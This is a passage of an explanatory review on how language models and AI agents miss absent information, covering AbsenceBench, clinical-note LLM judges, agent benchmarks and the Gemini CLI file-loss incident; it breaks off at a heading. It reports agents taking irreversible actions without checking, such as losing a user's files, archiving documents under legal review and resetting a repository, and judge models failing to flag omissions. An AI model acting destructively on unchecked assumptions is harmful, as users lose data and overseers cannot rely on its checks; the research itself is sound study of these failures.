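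Prompts did little to correct the error. Watanabe and colleagues named the illusion, told the model to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's geometry, and asked it to reason step by step. None of this moved the answers outside their normal range. A hint against the error moved the average by 1.25 dots, and only telling the model the answer brought the average close to the top dot.

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general feature of human perception from people's descriptions of images. The illusion is obscure, and four models failed to name it in any of 80 attempts, so they probably weren't repeating an explanation they had read. But the study didn't compare base models with tuned ones or change the training text. The prompts didn't correct the error, but that doesn't show where it came from either, since an error from any stage of training could resist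 instructions.

The test's design allows a simpler explanation. The correct dot is at the top of the column, so any wrong answer is off in the same direction as people's errors. Qwen's answers averaged about 5.2 when it counted from the top and 5.4 when it counted from the bottom. If both answers meant the same dot, they would add up to 12. The model may partly have favoured the number 5, although people's answers didn't add up to 12 either (the average sum was 11.0). Watanabe and colleagues recommend testing with the correct dot in the middle of the column.

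### What writers leave out

Human text could also cause the error without containing examples of it, because writers usually describe what they did and rarely record what they did not check. Suppose administrators clear out 100 folders and write an account of each clean-up. They check the job schedule in 40 cases and always mention it. They skip the check in the other 60 and say so in only 3 of those accounts. A model trained on all 100 accounts would learn from text in which "I did not check the schedule" appears 3 per cent of the time, although it was true 60 per cent of the time.

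Some of the administrators may have set up the server themselves and known that no job used the folder, so they weren't being careless when they didn't mention it. A model trained on their text would then learn to delete folders as confidently as they did, but without the knowledge that justified their confidence. It could then ignore missing facts more than they did.

Accident reports may be an exception, because investigators have a reason to record that nobody checked the schedule. Training text might therefore mention skipped checks mostly in these reports and seldom in plans.

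This selection effect is a hypothesis that nobody appears to have tested. A researcher could continue pretraining two copies of a base model on the same accounts, but add a line to each account in one set about what the writer did not check. Both models would then receive the same instruction tuning and plan actions with important facts missing. If the model trained on the added lines allowed for the missing facts more often, even in subjects the accounts never covered, the difference would have to come from the text.

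## Language models asked to notice what is absent

A model can allow for a missing fact only if it notices that something is missing. The easiest test of this ability lets the model compare an incomplete text with the complete version. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by showing them an original document and a copy with some lines deleted, and asking them to list only the deleted lines.

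### Finding the deleted lines

The benchmark has about 4,300 examples in three domains: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, number sequences, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. About one line in ten is missing, and in the pull requests the missing lines are ones that the proposal adds or removes. The original and the copy together average 5,000 tokens, which is short for these models.

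Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which penalises both overlooked lines and false alarms:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of missing lines the model listed, *FP* the number of lines it listed that were not missing, and *FN* the number of missing lines it overlooked. Suppose the original is 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137 and the copy lacks 121. A model that answers "121" scores 1, and one that answers "121, 129" scores 2/3, or 0.67. A model that repeats all six numbers scores 2/7, or 0.29, because five of them were not missing.

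Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on had the best average across the three domains, 71.2 per cent. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poetry, but only 30.9 on pull requests, where no model scored above 40.0. GPT-4o averaged 42.0. A simple program that compares the two versions line by line could solve every example.

Switching on reasoning raised scores by only 7.9 per cent and added about 8,000 tokens per example, more than the two documents combined. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been reproducing the original to find the gaps.

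### Inserted lines and marked gaps

Fu and colleagues then tested three models on the reverse task of finding lines added to the copy. In another version of the original task, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". The table shows F1 scores in per cent.

| Model and domain | Deleted lines | Deleted lines, gaps marked | Inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poetry | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
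| GPT-4.1-mini, poetry | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poetry | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pull requests | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, pull requests | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, pull requests | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

Scores for deleted lines averaged 57 points lower than scores for inserted ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter and the models were told this in the prompt. A model could pick them out of a poem by their subject without looking at the original. A fairer test would insert lines by the same poet.

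Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which most current language models draw on earlier text. At each position the model computes a query *q*, which is a list of *n* numbers, and compares it with a key *k* for every token it can draw on. Token *j* receives the weight

*w*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*n*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*n*)

so tokens whose keys match the query have the most influence on what the model computes next. An inserted line has keys of its own. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy, so the copy contains no key for the gap.

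However, the deleted line still has keys in the original. A model could search the copy for each original line, and a deletion would then show up as a failed search. Attention represents a failed search poorly because its weights always add up to 1, so some other tokens receive them when nothing matches.

Scores rose in every case when the gaps were marked, which supports this explanation because a marker gives the model something to attend to. But a marker also shows where the gap is, so scores would rise under any explanation in which locating gaps is the hard part. Fu and colleagues did not examine attention inside the models. Claude scored 64.9 on pull requests with every gap marked, which suggests that something else also makes these examples hard.

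Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that consecutive missing lines are easier to reproduce than scattered ones. The scoring may also contribute, because any model that lists too many lines scores higher when more are missing. For example, a model that copies out the whole original scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of lines missing. That is 0.18 when a tenth are missing and 0.67 when half are.

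### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

These scores are for models from early 2025 or earlier. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4, a slightly later model, while testing whether AI agents can reproduce published experiments. With the original prompts, Sonnet 4 scored 98.6 on poetry, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on pull requests.

The rerun is not directly comparable with the original. In the first attempt, the model stopped following the instructions on long prompts and scored 71.3 over all examples together. Benjelloun and colleagues then ran the examples in smaller chunks, checked that no rows were missing or out of order, and repeated chunks where necessary, which raised the score to 96.1.

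The low score on pull requests reflects a different kind of error, which is reporting lines that were not missing. Claude Sonnet 4 found 99.9 per cent of the missing lines, but it listed about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than 4 were missing.

A brief search found no AbsenceBench score for a model released in 2026. In June 2026, the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place. The poetry and number tasks are probably close to solved, but it is unclear whether the pull-request task is. An agent that has both versions of a file can avoid the problem by running a file-comparison program.

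### Omissions in clinical notes

Few real documents come with a complete copy that would show what is missing. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. *One note in three* (2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3 per cent of 565 notes from three such products, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Checking every note by hand would be expensive, so companies use a second language model as a judge to read the transcript and note and report problems.

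In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice omission errors, where the note leaves out something it should contain, as well as commission errors, where it adds or alters something. They first needed notes known to be complete. Clinicians' notes were unsuitable because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript and other models check the list, then repaired the note until it contained all the listed facts.

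Each repaired note was then paired with damaged copies. Each copy contained one error, either an omission, such as a missing penicillin allergy, or a commission, such as an altered dose. The main test used 293 omission pairs and 202 commission pairs. Because the two notes in a pair are otherwise identical, a difference in the judge's scores should reflect the error and not the note's length or style.

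The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the damaged note lower, plus half the share of ties, so guessing gives 0.5. Under one design, the judge rated the damaged note lower in 27 per cent of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63 per cent, for a paired score of 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

Fox and colleagues built eight judge designs by combining three choices: whether to check only accuracy or also completeness, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times. Paired scores ran from 0.792 to 0.944 for commissions and from 0.500 to 0.634 for omissions. Unsurprisingly, the lowest omission score came from a judge that checked only accuracy, but the judges that also checked completeness reached only 0.539 to 0.634.

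In practice, a judge sees one note without the paired version to compare it with. Under this condition, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two designs flagged more than 40 per cent of the notes with omissions, but also about 32 per cent of the clean ones.

A Gemini judge showed the same gap. In the two designs tested, its paired scores were about 0.95 for commissions but only 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. On single notes, one of these designs detected about a fifth of omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4 per cent, so how well a judge does on single notes depends on the model.

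Changing the prompt's wording helped little. The prompt for one judge already in commercial use included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line did not improve detection, which was 13.1 per cent without it. Replacing the line with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6 per cent, but the judge still flagged 12.1 per cent of clean notes.

### Turning a gap into a list of checks

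Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to examine. Their remedy replaces it with many questions about particular facts, in four steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It finds about 39 on average.
2. A second call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
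3. For each remaining fact, a model decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all, and looks again at any it marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters as much as the list because averaging the verdicts hides an omission. One missing fact among 38 lowers a note's coverage by less than 3 percentage points. On a held-out set of pairs, the rule in step 4 detected 20.6 per cent of omissions, while averaging detected 7.6 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

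The second method came from a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better. One of its prompts instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note included each one. This prompt helped little until Fox and colleagues let the judge reason at length before answering. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight original designs on the full test set.

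| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, commissions | Omissions detected | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact checks | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The fact-by-fact method costs $0.45 per note and identifies the missing fact. The single prompt costs about $0.05 but returns only a score, so someone still has to reread the note to find the problem. The fact-by-fact method also needs a separate judge to catch added false statements, because adding one does not remove any true fact from the note.

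Requiring the judge to answer about every fact seems to help more than giving it the list of facts. On the held-out pairs, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570 without the list and 0.634 with it. With longer reasoning, it reached 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it. A judge that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786 without longer reasoning.

Fox and colleagues made the test notes from fact lists, which could favour a method that also uses fact lists. They respond that a cruder list-based method, with different prompts and a different model extracting the facts, reached 0.801 on the same pairs. This makes it less likely that the result depends on matching prompts, but clinicians outside the team have not confirmed that the omissions matter.

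Both methods had more difficulty with the 261 real notes from the three commercial products, where the fact-by-fact method flagged 22.4 per cent of the notes in which reviewers had found no fault and the single prompt flagged 44.2 per cent. Some of these flags may be correct, because real notes leave out more than the repaired ones. With a new threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt detected 32.2 per cent of omissions and flagged 5.2 per cent of the notes without a known fault.

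### Facts that survive elsewhere

Both methods fail when the fact removed from one section still appears elsewhere in the note. If a note loses "allergic to penicillin" from its allergies section but the treatment plan says "avoid penicillin because of allergy", a check for whether the note mentions the allergy will correctly return yes. To find the fault, the judge has to check for the allergy in the specific section where it belongs.

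The main test by Fox and colleagues included 57 such pairs. The fact-by-fact method flagged none of the damaged notes, and the single prompt flagged 4. The best original design had a paired score of 0.526 on these pairs, compared with 0.690 on pairs where the fact had disappeared completely.

Some of these may not be serious errors, since a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 cases that Fox and colleagues built, the remaining statement was under a different heading, where a doctor looking up the patient's allergies might not see it. They suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

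### How people handle absent features

People also find absence harder to use than presence in some tasks. In *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (1980), Newman, Wolff and Hearst had students work out what distinguished "good" displays of symbols from the others. They found the rule far more easily when a particular symbol appeared only on the good displays than when it appeared only on the others and its absence marked the good ones. The symbol separated the two groups equally well in both cases, so the difference was not due to the information available to the students.

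The results for models are similar, but the tasks differ. The students had to discover which symbol mattered, whereas models in AbsenceBench receive the original and instructions on exactly what to look for. Fu and colleagues think models fail for different reasons than people, but they did not test people on their benchmark.

The closest human comparison for the clinical study suggests that omissions are not always harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The comparison is rough because the documents and task were different.

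### When nothing shows what should be there

AbsenceBench gives the model the complete original, and the clinical judges have a transcript that contains every fact they need. An agent working on a server usually has no such reference. Its situation is more like the one in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to questions about words. Some lists had two plausible wrong answers added, and others had two correct answers removed. The models had to generate the missing answers themselves to restore them.

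A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters caught 70.6 per cent of the added answers but restored only 10.0 per cent of the removed ones. The 72-billion-parameter version caught 86.0 per cent and restored 37.5 per cent. But it also proposed an average of more than five additions to lists that were already complete, so part of its improvement may come from suggesting more answers.

An agent's task is harder because nobody tells it how many items are missing, or whether any are. If it writes its own list of what could go wrong, the list can have the same gaps as a pruned fault tree. The clinical method works because the transcript limits what the list has to cover.

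An agent can sometimes partly replace the question "does anything use this folder?" with questions it can answer. Before deleting the folder, it could read the server's job schedule and check whether each job uses the folder.

The schedule may be incomplete, so the agent must also judge whether the schedule can support a "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests this by giving a model some evidence and asking whether an observed absence justifies a negative answer, as under the closed-world rule, or leaves the matter unknown, as under the open-world rule. One version of the prompt omits the rule for deciding, to measure what the model does by default. A model could make the wrong choice here even if it can find every deleted line in a poem.

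Noticing a gap also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) labels sentences in models' reasoning by whether they state that information is missing. A sentence counts even if it then proposes making an assumption and continuing. An agent could write "I don't know whether a job uses this folder, so I will assume that none does" and then delete the folder. This is default fill-in, which better detection would not prevent.

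## Agents that act before looking in household and app tasks

An agent can often fill a gap in its information by running one more command, such as opening the job schedule before it deletes a folder. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents fail because they skip such checks, and whether making them check improves their results.

### Household chores and everyday apps

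Jiang and colleagues used two sets of simulated tasks. One is ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent receives a list of the furniture in a room and a task, such as putting a clean apple on the desk. It then types commands, and each reply describes only what the agent can see from its current position, so it doesn't know where the apple is until it reaches the right place.

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, a calendar, file storage and shopping, with data for an invented user. The agent writes short programs that call the apps' functions. Some functions only return data, while others change something, such as by sending a message or placing an order. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already contains three other items. An agent that orders the whole cart without looking at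 it first also buys those three items.

### Sorting the failed runs

Jiang and colleagues took 30 failed runs from each set of tasks and sorted them by whether the agent had the information it needed when it acted. The agent was GPT-5-mini, running in a standard loop that alternates written reasoning with actions.

| State of the needed information | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained it | 11 (36.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
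| The agent had it but did not use it | 10 (33.3%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| The failure had another cause | 9 (30.0%) | 2 (6.7%) |

For AppWorld, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each run alongside a report of what the task required, then chose the main cause from a list of seven. The first row combines two of these causes: the agent never called a function that would have returned the fact, or it assumed a name, value or format it had never seen. The paper describes no human check of the labels. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be from about 22 to 54 per cent.

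The ALFWorld figures are weaker evidence than the AppWorld figures because a script classified the runs by searching for set phrases. It put a run in the first row if the agent had not seen enough of the objects it needed, even if the agent had searched many places and so had not acted before looking. It also recorded an overlooked fact whenever the agent saw the object but failed to pick it up, clean it or deliver it, whatever the reason. In about a third of AppWorld failures, the agent lacked facts it could have looked up.

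This percentage is a share of failures, not of all tasks. GPT-5-mini failed about 36 per cent of the easier AppWorld tasks, so if the sample is typical, missing facts were the main cause of failure in about 13 per cent of all attempts at those tasks.

### A note in an unexpected format

In some of these runs, the agent found the right note or document but wrote a program to process it without reading it first. Jiang and colleagues describe this pattern only in general terms, but a note from their prompts shows how such a run might go. A friend has texted to ask for films by David Fincher, and the user wants the agent to reply with titles from the note. Each title in the note is on its own line, with the director's name on the line below.

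Suppose the agent finds the note but doesn't open it. It expects entries like "Fight Club (David Fincher)" and writes a program that keeps only lines in that form. The program returns an empty list. The agent then replies that the user has no Fincher films to recommend, although the note contains two.

The agent has assumed a typical format for a note it has not seen, which is default fill-in. It has then taken the empty result as proof that there are no such films, which is closed-world reasoning. The program could not have found a title in the note's actual format, so the empty result is not evidence either way. The agent could have checked the format first with one call to print the note.

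Some wrong assumptions are easier to notice than the one about the film note, where nothing in the output indicates a mistake. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, the agent assumes that an app calls an identifier card_id when the real name is payment_card_id. A program that uses a nonexistent name will usually stop with an error, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

Agents also stop looking too early. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from every app, deleted it from a single app and never checked whether the others stored it.

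### Making the agent look first

To address this, Jiang and colleagues instructed the agent in its prompt to list every app's functions before starting, and to read a file's actual content before writing code to process it. They also added a second model that reviews any proposed action that would change something. This model reads the history of the run, looks up missing facts with read-only functions, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the agent receives the relevant evidence, or directions for finding it, and tries again.

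The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. AppWorld has a normal set of tasks and a harder "challenge" set.

| Model and tasks | Standard loop | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, AppWorld normal | 63.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, AppWorld challenge | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AppWorld normal | 88.1 | 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AppWorld challenge | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, AppWorld normal | 71.4 | 81.5 |
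| Qwen3.5-27B, AppWorld challenge | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, ALFWorld | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, ALFWorld | 80.7 | 88.1 |

Every score rose, though each ALFWorld gain was only eight more tasks out of 109. The remedy targets both facts the agent never obtained and facts it had but didn't use, so the totals don't show how much of the gain came from addressing each problem.

On the harder tasks, the instructions alone raised GPT-5-mini's score from 42.0 to 60.4, and the second model added only 2.2 points. This suggests that the instructions were the main part of the remedy on those tasks, although Jiang and colleagues consider the second model the main part. On the normal tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the second model another 6.0. GPT-5-mini could therefore already find many of the facts it needed, but often didn't look for them until told to. Asking about the missing side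 had a similar effect on people who predicted jury votes.

When GPT-5-mini reviewed and revised each action before taking it, but did not look at more of the environment, its score fell slightly on AppWorld and from 70.6 to 62.4 on ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues often saw it reject actions because of incorrect assumptions about the environment.

In ALFWorld, the second model writes a report on the current state without approving or rejecting anything. It marks unseen facts as "unknown" and lists the places the agent has not visited. It is not allowed to guess, for example, that apples are usually in the fridge. The report also repeats facts the agent has already seen, so the experiment cannot show whether marking the gaps helped.

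### Captions on the wrong device

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found in *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) that agents skip similar checks on a simulated iPhone. They tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests with unstated requirements that the agent could discover by checking the phone. Another language model simulated the phone from a written specification. The prompt stated that the agent could not see the apps' internal states and had to query them.

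In one scenario, a user asks for help with captions during a lecture. The phone is playing through an Apple TV in the lecture room using AirPlay, Apple's system for sending sound and video to other devices. The Apple TV has its own caption settings, but most agents turned on the phone's captions. Gemini 3 Flash first checked which device was playing, then turned on captions there.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that agents failed to check the playback device in 73 per cent of AirPlay-related scenarios across eight models. They drew their failure analysis from 156 runs in which the agent met some requirements but not others, so this figure probably leaves out runs that met every requirement. They also kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The figure therefore does not estimate how often agents would make this mistake on real phones.

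Agents also act before checking in other scenarios. In one, a user at a theatre rehearsal asks for visual alerts for calls, and the agent turns on the flash without checking whether the phone is in silent mode, which needs a separate setting. Across five models, agents made this kind of mistake in 67 per cent of the flash scenarios. When asked to archive old documents, 68 per cent of agents didn't check the files' review status and archived some that were awaiting legal review.

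The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of scenarios. Giving six of the models more time to reason changed their scores by between −3.4 and +1.5 points. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that reviewing an action does not replace checking the facts.

### Assumptions that agents do not revisit

Unchecked assumptions also appear in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a broader study of agent failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They lengthened the tasks in stages, then used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories.

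One category is "false assumption". In one example, a database agent assumes that every table has a column called created_at. In another, an agent decides which files belong to the user without checking who owns them. The category also includes errors that don't involve hidden state, where the agent already had the fact it needed. For example, a robot places a red block in a red bowl although the instruction asked for a bowl of a different colour.

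False assumptions account for less than 27.5 per cent of the failures, because Wang and colleagues' figure also includes memory limits and forgotten constraints. The categories are also somewhat subjective. On 40 failed runs, two human annotators had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Longer tasks give an early assumption more chances to do damage. Wang and colleagues argue that agents adopt an assumption, reuse it over many steps, and treat later results as confirmation instead of checking it again. Suppose an agent with administrator rights guesses which files the user owns and changes the permissions on all the others. The commands would succeed whoever owned the files, but the agent may take their success as confirmation of its guess. Wang and colleagues propose this explanation but do not measure how often agents fail to revisit an assumption.

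### Which error the examples show

The table classifies the examples by the most natural reading of what the agent did.

| Action | What the agent did not check | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the whole cart | Whether it contained other items | Treating the unseen as absent |
| Deleting a payment card from one app | Whether other apps stored it | Treating the unseen as absent |
| Archiving old documents | Whether any awaited legal review | Treating the unseen as absent |
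| Processing the film note | How the note was laid out | Default fill-in |
| Using the name card_id | What the app called the identifier | Default fill-in |
| Turning on captions | Which device was playing | Default fill-in |
| Turning on flash alerts | Whether the phone was in silent mode | Default fill-in |
| Searching by created_at | Which columns the table had | Default fill-in |
| Changing file permissions | Who owned the files | Default fill-in |

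Default fill-in accounts for six of the nine examples, but this is only a rough indication of how common it is, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate their points. Jiang and colleagues' labels for AppWorld would give a better measure because they distinguish facts the agent never looked up from values it assumed, but the published shares combine the two.

An agent that deletes a payment card from one app may never have thought of the other apps, or it may have assumed that they store no card because most don't. Its actions alone may not show which error it made, but its written reasoning could help.

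None of the examples clearly shows undiscounted confidence, because the studies did not measure how sure the agents were. The iPhone study comes closest, since its agents acted without checking even though their instructions explained what they could not see. But an agent can also act while unsure if it considers the risk acceptable.

### Facts the agent has but does not use

In a third of the AppWorld failures, the agent already had the information it needed but made too little use of it. WYSIATI does not explain these failures, because it describes relying too much on the information at hand.

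Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for unused information inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, navigate a nine-by-nine text grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent could see the whole grid at every step, so it had nothing hidden to discover.

Okcu and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activations, and tested them on states left out of the training. With activations from before the model started reasoning, the probes always identified whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. With activations from after the reasoning, they were right in about 89 per cent of cases. The agent's exact position was much harder to recover.

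In a related experiment with a four-room grid, Okcu and colleagues used probes of the model's activations to predict moves. They predicted the agent's actual moves correctly in 45.4 per cent of test cases, but the best available moves in 96.0 per cent. The activations therefore contained enough information for better moves than the agent often made. Part of the difference may arise because the best moves follow a consistent rule, unlike the agent's. A probe can also extract information that the model never uses.

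Three direct examples avoid that problem. In each, the agent tried to walk into a wall, but when Okcu and colleagues asked the model separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The question may have drawn attention to the wall, so this doesn't prove that the model was using that fact when it chose the move.

The model's written reasoning strongly affected its choices. Okcu and colleagues showed the model one grid with reasoning it had written for another decision. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the other decision, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the grid it was shown. This lends some support to Wang and colleagues' account, since an assumption an agent writes down early could outweigh later evidence in the same way. However, the experiment tested single decisions, not assumptions carried through a long task.

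So in some failures, the agent does represent the fact. This is less clear for facts it has never observed. If an agent has seen no sign of the backup job, its activations cannot contain the job's actual schedule, but they could still encode that the agent has not checked it. A researcher could train a probe to detect this and run it on agents that are about to delete a folder. If the probe succeeded, the problem would be that the agent registered the gap in its knowledge but either failed to act on it or judged that it did not matter.

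### When not looking is reasonable

Every look takes time, and no agent can check everything. Decision theory measures the value of a look by how much it is expected to improve the choice. If *U*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* when the true state is *s*, then learning the state before acting is worth

E[ maxₐ *U*(*a*, *s*) ] − maxₐ E[ *U*(*a*, *s*) ]

The first term is the average result when the agent knows the state and picks the best action for it. The second is the average result of the best single action it can pick without knowing the state. Okcu and colleagues use the same quantity in their analysis of the grid. Looking is worthwhile when the difference between the two terms exceeds the penalty for looking.

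Suppose deleting an unused folder saves 10 minutes of other work, and leaving it alone saves nothing. The table gives the value, in minutes, of finding out for certain whether a job uses the folder.

| Chance that a job uses it | Cost of a wrong deletion | Best result without looking | Result after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 30 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
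| 1% | 3,000 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

If the check takes one minute, the agent should look in the first and third cases but not in the second, where a job is unlikely and the damage is easy to repair. In the third case, an agent that doesn't look should leave the folder alone. Checking is valuable there because it usually lets the agent delete the folder safely.

A partial look is worth less. In the first case, reading a small part of the job schedules might reveal a job only 10 per cent of the time. That would be worth 0.6 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. Listing the folder again would be worth nothing.

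Most phone users who ask for captions probably want them on the phone itself, so an agent that turns them on there will usually be right. The benchmark has an unusually high share of cases where this assumption fails, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected for difficulty. But in the iPhone scenarios, an agent could find out which device was playing with one call, and by default it could take up to 50 steps. An agent that never considered the other device would not have checked, however easy checking was.

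The remedy that Jiang and colleagues tested made agents look more often. In the normal AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini had made an average of 40.2 calls to read information by its tenth action that changed something, compared with 24.3 in the standard loop. In the harder tasks, the averages by the fifteenth such action were 203.2 and 122.7. The second model also used more computation. The results show that looking more led to more completed tasks, but task scores don't count the added calls or computation, so they don't show whether every extra look was worthwhile.

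When an agent looks also seems to matter. Jiang and colleagues told the agent only to survey the apps before starting, and its score on the normal tasks fell slightly, from 63.7 to 61.9. At that point, the agent didn't know which action it would need to check, and it could have seen the useful facts many steps before it acted.

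## Two incidents in which agents built on a false fact

Researchers can reset a simulated phone when an agent acts on a wrong assumption, but a real user may have no way to recover. In July 2025, a product manager reported that Google's coding agent had lost his files after wrongly assuming that a folder existed. In 2026, a personal assistant sent its owner an analysis of an industry crisis that had never happened. In both cases, an early step apparently failed and the agent continued as if it had worked.

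### The folder that may not have existed

Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which quotes a report by Mashable, identifies the user as Anuraag Gupta of the security firm Cyware. He is not a developer and was experimenting with Gemini CLI, an agent that works through a computer's command line. Readers quote his request and the agent's main commands in a discussion on frontpage, a site that copies threads from the programmers' forum Hacker News. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project".

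The agent ran `mkdir` to create the destination folder one level above the working folder. It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` stands for every file in the working folder and `..` for the folder above. The files left the working folder, but its subfolders stayed. One reader explained that `*` doesn't cover subfolders, which is probably why the agent then tried to move them separately.

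An attempt to undo the changes failed. The agent wrote that mkdir had "likely failed silently", that it had misread its move commands as successful, and that it could not find the files.

| Step | Basis for it |
|---|---|
| The agent ran mkdir | Gupta's record of the session |
| mkdir failed, so there was no destination folder | Inference by the agent and Gupta |
| The agent ran the move commands | Gupta's record |
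| The files left the working folder | Gupta's record, as readers describe it |
| Each file overwrote the one before it | Gupta's inference, which readers dispute |
| The agent could not find the files | The agent's message to Gupta |

Nobody has independently confirmed any of these steps. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* calls the session record "purported" and lists only one news report.

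That report, WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), repeats Gupta's explanation of the loss. The Windows move command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist. According to Gupta, the command renamed each file "anuraag_xyz project", overwriting the previous one, until only the last was left.

Several readers on Hacker News doubted Gupta's explanation. One said the last file should still have been there under its new name, but the command output showed no such file. Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and a third wrote that it creates the missing folder. These last two claims contradict each other, and the thread doesn't establish where the files went. Gupta had warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. His explanation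 is coherent, and the incident database repeats it with hedges, but the missing file is evidence against it.

The agent's explanation is also weak evidence. As one reader noted, when a model explains its earlier actions, it rereads the conversation and produces a plausible reason. The agent may have had no better evidence than Gupta had that mkdir failed.

### Where one look would have helped

If mkdir did fail, listing the parent folder would have revealed the error before the agent moved any files. The agent said it could not search outside the working folder, so its ordinary file tools may not have allowed this. But it was about to move files to that location through the command line, so it could have tried to list the parent folder the same way, and would have had a reason to stop if the command was refused.

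If Windows did create the folder, something else caused the loss, and this check would not have prevented it. Moving one file and confirming that it arrived would have revealed the problem under either explanation, with only one file at risk.

The agent saw the working folder after the first move, but this could not reveal the error, because files disappear from their original folder whether a move succeeds or destroys them. For this error, *d* was therefore zero. The observation was consistent with the agent's plan but did not test it, much as one side's arguments are consistent with one another.

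The agent could still reasonably think that mkdir had probably worked. Suppose that 2 per cent of such commands fail and that the agent sees an error message for nine in ten of the failures. If it sees no message, the formula gives a probability of about 0.2 per cent that the folder is missing. But if a missing folder means losing files that took 3,000 minutes to produce, the expected loss is about 6 minutes of work, while listing the directory to check takes seconds. The agent's mistake was to rely on default fill-in before a step it could not reverse.

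Nobody knows how often Gemini CLI made this mistake, because users don't post about sessions where it created a folder and moved their files safely. The problem is probably not limited to Gemini CLI. In the same thread, a user described Claude trying to reset a code repository without checking whether it contained changes other than Claude's own.

### How an error message became a crisis

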